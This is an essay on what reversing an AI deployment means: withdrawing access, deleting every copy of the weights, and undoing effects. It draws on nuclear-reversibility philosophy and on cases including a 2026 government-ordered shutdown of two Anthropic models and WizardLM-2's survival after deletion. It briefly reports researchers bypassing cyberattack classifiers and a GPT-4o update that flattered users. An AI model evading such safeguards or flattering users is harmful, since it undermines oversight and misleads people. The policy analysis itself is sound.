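# What it means to reverse an AI deployment: withdrawing the model versus undoing its effects

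## Releasing a model, and three things "reversing" it can mean

Deployment means making an AI model available for use, whether as a hosted service, as files anyone can download, or as an agent that acts on other computer systems. Reversing a deployment can mean three things, and a developer can promise one without promising the others. Withdrawal means the provider ends access to the model. Removal means every copy of the model is gone, wherever it was kept. Restoration means someone has undone the effects of the model's use and returned the world to an earlier or intended state.

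### What a developer releases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of researchers, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or text generation. A model's weights store what it has learned, as numbers that developers adjust repeatedly during training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says the weights define the model's behaviour by setting how much importance it gives to different parts of its input. They are also the expensive part, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

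A model's weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Copying costs almost nothing compared with training. It leaves the original in place, and the owner may never learn that it happened.

A derivative is a model made from another model. People can train the existing weights further on new data, which is called fine-tuning, or compress the weights so that they run on a smaller machine. They can also train a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of the first, which is called distillation. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so a customer who can only send a model questions can collect the answers and train on them. A model may therefore have derivatives elsewhere even if its weights never leave the developer's servers.

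It is not obvious whether a derivative should count as the same model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether trained models leak personal data, treats a retrained model as a new release that needs its own assessment. That is sensible for a privacy test but awkward for someone trying to get a faulty model out of circulation, because developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, which can then spread under a new file name.

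Who holds the weights depends on the kind of deployment. With a hosted service, they stay on computers the provider controls. Users send questions through a web page or their own software, and the provider's machines run the model and return the answers. Only the provider can change the model, and a change reaches every user. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the files, and the provider then normally keeps the fine-tuned version too. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) lists what a provider can do when it discovers a problem: block certain users, limit how often they can send requests, filter outputs, forbid particular uses, or shut the model down.

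In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's files for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People who download them can then copy, fine-tune, host and share the model in ways that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes as "beyond the original developers' visibility, influence, or intent". The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

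A developer may also give the weights only to a single named partner, such as a contractor or a university laboratory. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* counts this, like publishing the weights, among the releases that nobody can withdraw, although it seems much closer to a hosted service and the two kinds of release call for different assessments. The developer can ask for the files back, and a contract may oblige the partner to delete them, but returning the files doesn't prove that the partner has no other copies.

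Agents differ from chatbots in that their outputs change things directly, whether the provider or the user holds the weights. An agent is an AI system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may already have sent an email by the time anyone reviews its decision. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by what can be recovered afterwards, and its examples include effects that switching off the agent would not reverse. People may remember a public message after someone deletes it, and restoring an earlier version of a file can erase what a colleague wrote in the meantime.

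### The hospital assistant

A hypothetical example helps separate the three meanings. A company trains a model to advise doctors on drug doses and hosts it for a hospital. A contractor needs a copy of the weights to connect the assistant to patient records, and keeps that copy on its own server. After doctors have used the assistant for a month, a pharmacist notices that it recommends too much of a blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, and the company switches it off the same afternoon. By then, doctors have followed the faulty advice for several dozen patients. Most have come to no harm, but a few have had serious bleeds, and one has died.

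Has the company reversed the release?

The deployment has been reversed in the sense of withdrawal, which means ending access through the channels that the provider controls. Here there was only one channel, and no doctor at the hospital can reach the assistant any more. A spokesman can truthfully tell reporters that the company has pulled the product.

If reversing the release means removing the model, the release has not been reversed. The contractor still has a complete, working copy. Perhaps nobody is running it, and the contractor may have forgotten about it. But an engineer could start it up next year for a different hospital, with the fault still in it, and the company would have no way of knowing. Strict removal would also require the company to delete its own files, which it may have good reason to keep, since it needs the model to find out what went wrong.

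Restoration has not happened either. Some patients are still taking the wrong dose, and their charts still list it as correct, so the next doctor may renew the prescription. The hospital can correct these errors with some effort. It cannot bring back the patient who died, but it can compensate the family, which means making up for an effect without undoing it. Restoration also needs a baseline against which to judge success. This could be the hospital as it was the day before the assistant arrived, or as it would be now if the assistant had never come, including any mistakes its doctors would have made unaided.

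Small changes to the story change the answers one at a time. Suppose that the contractor wipes its server, the company deletes its own files, and no other copy or derivative exists. Removal is then complete, but it does not help the patients who bled. Suppose instead that the company never switches the assistant off. The pharmacist spots a wrong prescription, calls the ward, and gets the dose corrected before it does any harm. She has repaired that effect even though the model is still in use.

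The notions are distinct but not wholly independent. Removing a model also withdraws it, because a provider with no weights left has nothing to serve. But a provider can withdraw a model without removing it, as in the case of the contractor's server.

If a leftover copy counts as a difference from the baseline, then restoration includes removal, because nobody can fully restore the world without removing every copy. It seems better to define restoration as undoing only the effects on people, records, institutions and the like. The world could then count as restored even if a copy remained, for instance if the company had switched the assistant off within the hour, before any doctor consulted it.

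Even so, a model in use keeps producing new effects. The pharmacist can correct one prescription while the assistant is running, but anyone who wants to undo the whole deployment will in practice have to stop it first. Undoing the effects that remain usually takes longer than stopping it.

### Bergen's two conditions, and why AI needs a third notion

The distinction matters because people accept risky releases partly because they expect that someone can take them back. O'Brien reasonably argues that developers should have the means to restrict a model after release, since testing beforehand is unlikely to catch every problem. But if the developer means withdrawing the model and the public thinks this includes undoing its effects, the public is taking a larger risk than it agreed to.

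Philosophers of technology faced a version of this problem before AI developers did, in the debate over nuclear power. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Ibo van de Poel (2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Nuclear energy partly fits this definition. Engineers have run reactors for over fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging the risks of waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

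Van de Poel's proposal responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what its social effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, society has often built so much around the technology that it is hard to change. Better prediction only partly solves this problem, so Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens, and being prepared to stop. He starts from ethical codes for medical experiments on human subjects and arrives at sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly. One is the "possibility and willingness to adapt or stop the experiment", which requires willingness as well as ability. Another is that harm should be reversible or, where that is impossible, that the people harmed should be compensated.

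Jan Peter Bergen's doctoral thesis, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017), which van de Poel supervised, considers the case in which the experimenters learn that they should not continue. Bergen argues that to prepare for this, they need a reversible technology, one that meets two conditions. It must be possible to stop its further development and deployment in a society, and to undo its undesirable material, institutional or symbolic outcomes. He grants that reversibility is a matter of degree, and ranks several ways of undoing an outcome by how close they come to the ideal.

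He drew the two conditions from the early nuclear programmes of India, France and the United States. The American programme shows why the first condition is not enough by itself. Applications for new plants stopped at the end of the 1970s, so in one sense the country did stop, but the existing plants kept running and producing radioactive waste.

Bergen's *Reversible Experiments* (2016) applies the same test to burying nuclear waste deep underground and concludes that burial, though it looks cautious, falls short on both counts. American institutions had committed so heavily to burial, and put so little into the alternatives, that changing course would be difficult, even though the country had no working repository for civil waste. Burial also does not undo the hazard, since it shuts the waste away without eliminating the danger and makes it harder for anyone to eliminate later. According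 to Bergen, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency gave public acceptance as one of its reasons for keeping disposal reversible for a time. This is an official body's judgement about what reassures people, not a measurement, but it suggests that the promise of reversal matters well outside AI.

Bergen's two conditions correspond roughly to withdrawal and restoration. In the hospital case, the company stopped the deployment but can undo only some of the outcomes. The contractor's server fits neither category well.

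This gap would hardly matter for a reactor, because the company that shuts it down knows where it is. The closest thing to a leftover copy is the waste, which can't be duplicated like a file. It comes in packages that an operator can count and, until the repository closes, dig up again. The Nuclear Energy Agency has a separate word, retrievability, for the ability to recover them.

Removing copies is a separate condition because a copy that nobody is running is not a deployment and has not yet done anything, but it still lets someone else deploy the model. The other two conditions do cover a copy once it is used. If the contractor starts its copy up again, deployment has not stopped, and if that copy harms someone, there is a new outcome to undo. Anyone who prefers two conditions to three could therefore count removal as part of the first.

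Whether a release can be reversed also depends on who would do the reversing. When Bergen applies his first condition to waste burial, he asks whether an authorised body could reasonably switch to something else. An AI provider is that body for its own servers, and it can confirm a withdrawal by inspecting them. For files on a contractor's machine, the provider has to rely on the contractor's word, and for files that thousands of strangers have downloaded, there may be no such body.

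## Switching a model off

A provider has withdrawn a model when nobody outside the company can get new output from it through any channel the provider controls. The hospital assistant had one channel and one customer, so withdrawing it was simple. A large commercial model has many channels and customers, and a company can announce that it has switched the model off while many people are still using it.

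### Whose access ends

Some people use a hosted model through the provider's own app. Others use software that sends requests to the provider's API, the interface through which one program uses another. Large organisations often get the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app in August 2025, it kept the model running in the API. By the definition above, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from one product but had not withdrawn the model, though the difference would have mattered little to most people who used it in the app.

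A provider can also end access for only some people. In spring 2023 the Italian data protection authority objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, left it running elsewhere, and restored it in Italy after meeting the authority's demands. Blocking a country is fairly easy because an internet address gives a user's rough location. Blocking people of a particular nationality is much harder, which mattered in 2026.

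The definition leaves out the provider's own use, since it would be odd to say that a company running a model only to study a fault is keeping that model in circulation. But internal use can still do harm, because an agent that employees run inside the company can change things outside it. A provider that wants the public to know the model's status should say separately whether its staff still use it.

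A provider that has withdrawn a model normally keeps the weights and can start it again, so a withdrawal is itself easy to reverse.

The EU's AI Act defines "withdrawal" as any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines "recall" as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after it has been made available to the organisations that use it. Switching off a hosted model that customers are using is therefore closer to a recall, although most people would call it a withdrawal. Both definitions depend on the measure's aim, so a recall that fails is still legally a recall, whereas "we have switched it off" means that the model is no longer running.

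### Pauses, rollbacks and retirements

In a pause, the provider plans to bring the model back, usually after fixing something. In a rollback, it replaces the current version with an earlier one, so users still have a service. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. A retirement is the planned shutdown of a model the provider has replaced, normally announced in advance. In a permanent withdrawal, the provider ends access because it has decided that nobody should use the model. The withdrawal of Galactica, Meta's language model for scientists, comes close to this. Users found that it invented scientific papers, and Meta took it down in November 2022, three days after launch.

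When a provider switches a model off, users can't tell whether it is paused or permanently withdrawn, because it is unavailable either way. The difference is what the provider intends, which may change. As long as the weights exist, a withdrawal meant to be permanent could still be reversed.

A rollback also requires an earlier version that still runs and doesn't share the fault. If the previous version of the hospital assistant had recommended the same doses, going back to it would not have fixed the problem.

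### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The clearest test so far of how fast a provider can withdraw a widely used model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra protections, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like help with a cyberattack.

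On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around those protections. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success. A source at Anthropic said the company was then given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 pm Eastern Time, to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further detail. Fortune (2026) gave the same account of the 90 minutes, also from someone familiar with Anthropic, so both reports may rely on one person.

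Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. It was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that a company ignoring the letter would face financial and civil penalties.

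CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it had to exclude everyone to be sure of excluding every foreigner. It left its other models running.

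Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the notice preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, which was a little over four and a half hours after the letter. The technical work may have taken less time, since the company was also arguing with officials about the order.

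Turning the models back on took longer and happened in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. Customers who used Fable 5 through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft's Foundry regained access a little later.

*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) described this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The shutdown is good evidence that a provider can end access to a hosted model within hours, even one that Anthropic described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but it provides no evidence about whether the model's effects can be undone. Anyone who had used Fable 5 to write code between Tuesday and Friday still had the code,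 and anyone who had used it to find a flaw in a program still knew about the flaw. The government still had evidence of what the Amazon researchers had got out of the model. Anthropic had required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, which would help it trace misuse afterwards, a separate task from stopping access.

Anthropic could cut off everyone that evening, but it couldn't cut off only foreigners or block only the technique that Amazon had found. More than two weeks passed before it had a narrower fix, a new classifier that by Anthropic's own figures blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. O'Brien lists many corrections that are less drastic than a full shutdown. A provider would usually prefer one of those, but it can only use the ones that are ready when the problem appears.

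### Was the order justified?

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the Amazon finding was. Officials described it to the press as a serious breach. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the underlying model's full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known.

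Anthropic then tested the claim on other models and reported that several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents.

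This is specific, and other researchers could check it, although the tests are Anthropic's own and Anthropic showed Moussouris the report. The government has published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said such assessments happen at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that centre have tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the narrow technical question.

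The officials may still have acted reasonably. On Friday morning they had warnings from at least six companies and no time to run comparisons. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. If the models had been as dangerous as the warnings implied, waiting for better evidence would have been the wrong choice. Anthropic replied that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow bypasses, so recalling models on this standard would stop nearly all new releases. That seems right about the standard, but it counts more against repeating the order than against one precautionary pause.

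The two sides gave incompatible accounts of how Anthropic behaved. Officials complained of "recklessness" and said the company had dismissed their first concerns. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a voluntary pause would have avoided the whole episode. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and had never refused to fix anything. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous people with an interest in the outcome, and there is no good way to tell which account is right.

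Anthropic was already in conflict with the Trump administration. Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms the Pentagon wanted. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

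### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

In the Fable case, an outside authority forced a withdrawal that the provider didn't want. The provider of GPT-4o chose to withdraw it and was technically able to, but changed its mind within days.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and dropped GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. It seems to have assumed that people would be happy with the newer model, but many weren't. Some complained that the change had disrupted their work, and others wrote about GPT-4o as a friend or companion whose removal felt like a loss. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again, and it returned to their menu the following week.

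OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found a danger, so it gave up little by reversing the decision. A company that had discovered a serious fault might have refused. Still, the episode shows how much pressure users can put on a provider even when it offers them a newer model. Users may also be most attached to a model when withdrawing it matters most. If a model encouraged isolated people to depend on it, for example, the users who most needed it withdrawn would be the ones protesting.

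OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. People protested again, but by then OpenAI could point out that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still picked the model on a given day, and it had adjusted the personality of its newer models in response to the earlier complaints. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1% is probably still several hundred thousand people. But most users had switched to other models on their own in the six months since the first removal, which made the retirement much easier to carry out. Dependence on a model can fall if people have an alternative and time to switch.

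### Able, entitled and willing

A developer that promises "we can switch it off" is claiming at least to have the technical means. Van de Poel's condition for responsible experiments requires both the possibility of stopping and the willingness to stop. The Fable case adds a third requirement, that whoever wants to stop the deployment must have the authority to do it.

Technical ability is the easiest to establish in advance. The provider of a hosted model needs to know every channel through which it offers the model and be able to close each one. Some of those channels belong to other companies. Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access, and AWS did so that evening, but a provider with a less cooperative partner might wait longer. A company could test this before release by running a shutdown drill.

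A provider can normally discontinue its own product, although a contract with a hospital might oblige it to give notice first. It is less clear who may force an unwilling provider to do so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department assumed that it had this authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds the department gave. One is a 2018 statute on export controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of goods or technology reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

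Commerce was using both in new ways. The firm notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also published three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 based on the view that letting someone use software remotely, without handing over the code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it didn't have that power yet. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said that private letters of this type are not new but called the breadth of this one unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers.

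Because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards, the doubtful legal basis didn't affect how quickly access ended, but it would have mattered if the company had refused. A regulator that relies on shutdown orders would want its power to issue them settled beforehand, and the EU has gone further in that direction. Under the AI Act, once the relevant duties apply, providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules, and national authorities can step in if they don't. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has the tools to limit a model's spread. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

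Willingness is the hardest of the three to judge in advance. Anthropic could have switched Fable 5 off at 1 pm on 12 June as easily as it did that evening. If the accounts from both sides are right, officials asked it to and it declined because it thought the risk was small. The model was then three days old, so few people can have depended on it, and customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. But a shutdown is embarrassing and expensive for a company, and Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing earlier that month. A provider may be unwilling for commercial reasons or because it disagrees that there is a problem, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

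Companies become less willing to switch a model off as customers come to depend on it. O'Brien warns that restricting a model may be difficult in practice once customers rely on it, and recommends that developers work out fallback options for them beforehand. Suppose the hospital had used its dosing assistant for five years instead of a month. It might have cut its pharmacy staff, and newer doctors might never have learned to work out doses themselves. The company would have the same technical and legal power to switch the model off, but doing so would now cause harm, and the hospital's managers could reasonably ask for more time.

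A developer that says at launch "we can switch it off" is probably right, but switching a model off is easiest then, because hardly anyone would mind. It would be more useful for the developer to say what it would do after two years of use, and what its customers would use instead.

### An authorised body that cannot reasonably switch

Bergen asked whether an authorised body would be "reasonably able to switch" from waste burial to an alternative, and the same question applies here. The word "reasonably" matters because a body may have the legal power and the physical means to change course but be unable to do so without losses that no one would accept.

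In his view, the American plan at least partly fails the test. An agency would find it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to abandon burial within a reasonable time, although without a working civil site it would have almost nothing to abandon.

Bergen explains this by path dependence, in which a technology's history of small commitments, each hard to undo, makes it steadily harder to choose another one. In 1957 a National Research Council committee judged burial promising, and the Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of nuclear energy, built its plans around it. Research money went to burial, so only knowledge about burial grew. The commission did compare other options in the mid-1970s, including the seabed, the ice sheets and outer space, but only after its first proposed site, at Lyons in Kansas, had fallen through.

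A second decision then removed much of the remaining choice. The original plan was to reprocess spent fuel, which extracts reusable uranium and plutonium and leaves waste with a much shorter life. But by the late 1970s the commercial reprocessing plants had closed or never opened, and in 1977 President Carter deferred reprocessing indefinitely because he was concerned about nuclear weapons. That left the country with unprocessed fuel, which stays dangerous for far longer, and burial was already known as the option for long-term safety. Congress wrote burial into law in 1982 and in 1987 limited the search for a site to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but burial remained the preferred solution.

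One objection is that the United States may be stuck with burial only because nothing better exists, in which case the failure to switch is not a fault. Bergen accepts that nobody can prove officials would have refused a better option. But he argues that the lack of alternatives is partly a product of the same history, because nobody seriously developed anything else during the years of commitment to burial. This seems persuasive for waste policy, although it would take another history to show that any of the neglected options would have worked.

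The Fable and GPT-4o cases both pass Bergen's test, since OpenAI and Anthropic each had another model to offer. But they pass it only for a single model, and Bergen was asking about a whole technology. A hospital that replaces one dosing assistant with another has ended the first deployment, but its doctors depend on software for doses as much as before. If all such models turned out to share the fault, the hospital would need people who could still set doses without one. It would have to keep those people while the assistant seems to be working well, even though that is when they are easiest to do without.

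## Removing every copy of a model

Switching off a model doesn't delete its files, which is why Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back. To remove a model permanently, a developer has to find and delete every copy.

### Where the copies are

The developer's own copies are the easiest to find because it controls the machines they are stored on, though it usually has more than one. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work, and the later saves are also working models. Engineers make more copies for testing, and routine backups may duplicate all of these. With good records, the developer can track them down.

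A cloud company that sells access to the model may also keep the weights on its servers, usually under a contract that covers what happens to them when the arrangement ends. If the weights are public, though, a host can serve the model without asking the developer, and then there is no contract to enforce. Other copies are on customers' own machines, like the one on the contractor's server in the hospital example. Some customers insist on this because they can't send confidential records to someone else's computers.

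Public repositories such as Hugging Face and GitHub are websites where people post models and code for others to download. Deleting a model from a repository does not delete the copies people have already saved to laptops, office servers and external drives, and nobody keeps a full list of those copies.

Someone may also have stolen a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer that doesn't know about a theft can't ask for the files to be deleted, and a thief will ignore the request anyway.

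*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) points out that a developer loses control of a model one copy at a time. When somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all the powers of a host over that copy but keeps them over the copies on its own machines. Giving the files to one contractor is therefore much less serious than publishing them, because the developer loses control of only one copy and knows where it is, at least until the contractor passes it on.

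Bengio and colleagues write that released weights "cannot be recalled" and that nobody has a way to roll back all the existing copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* lists the inability to rescind access among five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't close one it has already published. Their admission carries some weight because several of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models.

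Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can delete it in seconds, but nobody both knows where all the copies are and has the power to make every holder delete theirs. If the developer takes the files down before anyone has downloaded them, it has reversed the release completely. The release becomes irreversible in practice when someone who would refuse to delete the model finishes downloading it, and the developer has no way of knowing when that happens.

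### WizardLM-2, April 2024

On 15 April 2024, Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and posted weights on GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft deleted them soon after, apparently within hours. The team apologised in a post that Android Authority reproduced, explaining that it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process. It had "accidentally missed" the required toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces text such as insults and threats.

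By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again under their own accounts. The following week, 404 Media concluded in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet.

OctoAI, which rented out access to models on its own servers, had just launched WizardLM-2 8x22B when the model was deleted. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the deletion caused a surge of interest, because people on Reddit presumed the model was toxic and wanted to try it, and that many made further copies. OctoAI kept its own copy running and listed it as "experimental" under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone checking hosts for "WizardLM" could easily have missed it.

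OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped. The model scored 98.33, where higher is better, and Mixtral 8x22B, the open-weight model that Microsoft had built it from, scored 89.46. OctoAI was not neutral, since it was selling access to the model and advertising its partnership with Vijil, and 9,900 automated prompts can't show that a model is safe. But if the scores are roughly right, the model Microsoft deleted was less toxic than Mixtral, which anyone could still download.

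More than two years later, the model is still easy to get. In July 2026, the page for one re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The page lists the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share the files. The licensor can't revoke that permission, so the people who re-uploaded the model were probably within their rights. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered the model, under Microsoft's name, for 62 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

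The case is good evidence that deleting a developer's own upload doesn't remove a model. It is weaker evidence about what a determined effort could achieve. The survival of such visible copies suggests that Microsoft, which declined to comment to 404 Media, never pressed hard for their removal. It had skipped a procedure and, as far as anyone knows, had not found a danger. A company that had discovered something alarming in the model would presumably have tried harder to remove the copies, although the licence and the private downloads would still have limited what it could do.

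### What counts as a copy

If Microsoft had tried to delete every copy of WizardLM-2, it would have had to decide what to look for, because some of the available files are compressed. The model consists of 141 billion numbers, which take up about 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or roughly 70 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits. MaziyarPanahi's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-GGUF* offers versions at several levels of compression, from 8 bits down to 1.

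Compressed versions of a model should count as copies, because people want a copy for its behaviour, and most of that survives compression. A compressed version is a different file containing different numbers, but people make it to run the same model on a smaller machine. A developer that deleted the 282-gigabyte original but left the 70-gigabyte version online would have achieved little. Heavy rounding does make a model worse, and at 1 bit it may be a poor imitation of the original.

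It is harder to say whether a further-trained version counts as a copy. WizardLM-2 was made by further training Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, and presumably got most of its abilities from it. But judging by Vijil's scores, the further training also changed it a good deal. If Mistral had decided to remove Mixtral from the world, whether WizardLM-2 had to go too might have depended on the reason. WizardLM-2 might have been exempt if the reason was toxicity, but if it was that Mixtral contained dangerous knowledge, WizardLM-2 probably contained it too.

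The same applies to the hospital assistant. If the contractor trains its copy further so that it answers in French, the new version will very likely still recommend too much blood thinner, and anyone trying to get rid of the fault would want that version deleted. But if the contractor trains it on corrected doses for patients with weak kidneys, and tests show that the fault has gone, deleting the new version would remove a better product just to make the withdrawal complete.

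This suggests that a derivative should count as a copy if it was made from the original and still has the property that led the developer to remove the original. This definition can include a new model trained only on the original's answers, because if some of those answers gave bad doses, the new model may well give them too. A narrower definition would exclude the new model, since it contains none of the original's weights and may be a different size.

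Models trained on another model's output vary in how much of its ability they acquire. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, trained a model to recognise flowers using only pictures that another model had generated. It was right 52% of the time, against 96% for a model trained on the original photographs. But the result is three years old and concerns images, and the team had deliberately made the generated pictures unlike the originals. Imitation can evidently work much better than it did in that experiment. The developers of WizardLM-2 relied on what they called a "fully AI powered synthetic training system", and in their own tests with human judges the largest model came out only slightly behind a version of GPT-4.

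It can also be hard to tell how much a student learned from its teacher. Achille and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business studied how to remove the influence of improperly used data from a model. They explain that nobody can simply "delete the data", because a trained model spreads what it has learned over an enormous number of parameters, and isolating the effect of any one piece is very difficult. The same is true of a student that learned partly from the hospital assistant's answers and partly from textbooks. If it overdoses patients with weak kidneys, the error may have come from either source.

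A definition based on the fault is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to test each derivative. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a released model doesn't carry over to versions that other people make from it, and the same must be true of a diagnosis. The developer also can't test versions it doesn't know about. Public repositories hold millions of models, Toh and Jain note, and a model's origin becomes harder to trace each time someone alters it and uploads the result.

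A developer may prefer to count only the original model and its compressed versions as copies, because it can at least check that count. This is reasonable if the developer is open about it, for example by saying "We have deleted the original and every compressed version we could find." Most people will take "The model is gone" to mean that derivatives have been deleted as well.

### Why deleting 99% may not be enough

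Suppose that 1,000 copies of a model exist, that everyone agrees on what counts as a copy, and that each deletion has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others. These assumptions are very optimistic for files scattered among strangers. Even so, ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000.

Very small failure rates still add up. To have an even chance of deleting every copy, each deletion would have to succeed with a probability of about 99.93%. For a 95% chance, that probability would have to be about 99.995%.

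The chance of removing every copy depends on whether the copies are deleted independently. Suppose all 1,000 copies sit on one company's servers and there is a 99% chance that the company obeys an order to wipe them. The expected number of survivors is ten, the same as if each copy had its own independent 99% chance of deletion, but the chance that none survives is 99% instead of nearly zero. Copies held by a few parties are therefore much easier to remove, and the expected number of survivors is a poor guide to whether removal will succeed.

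Assuming that every copy is equally easy to delete is also optimistic. If some holders are more willing than others but the average chance of deletion stays at 99%, the chance of complete removal falls below 0.004%. In the extreme case, 990 holders always comply and ten never do, so complete removal is impossible. A split like this is probably closer to the truth than equal willingness, since the people who most want to keep a model are the least likely to delete it.

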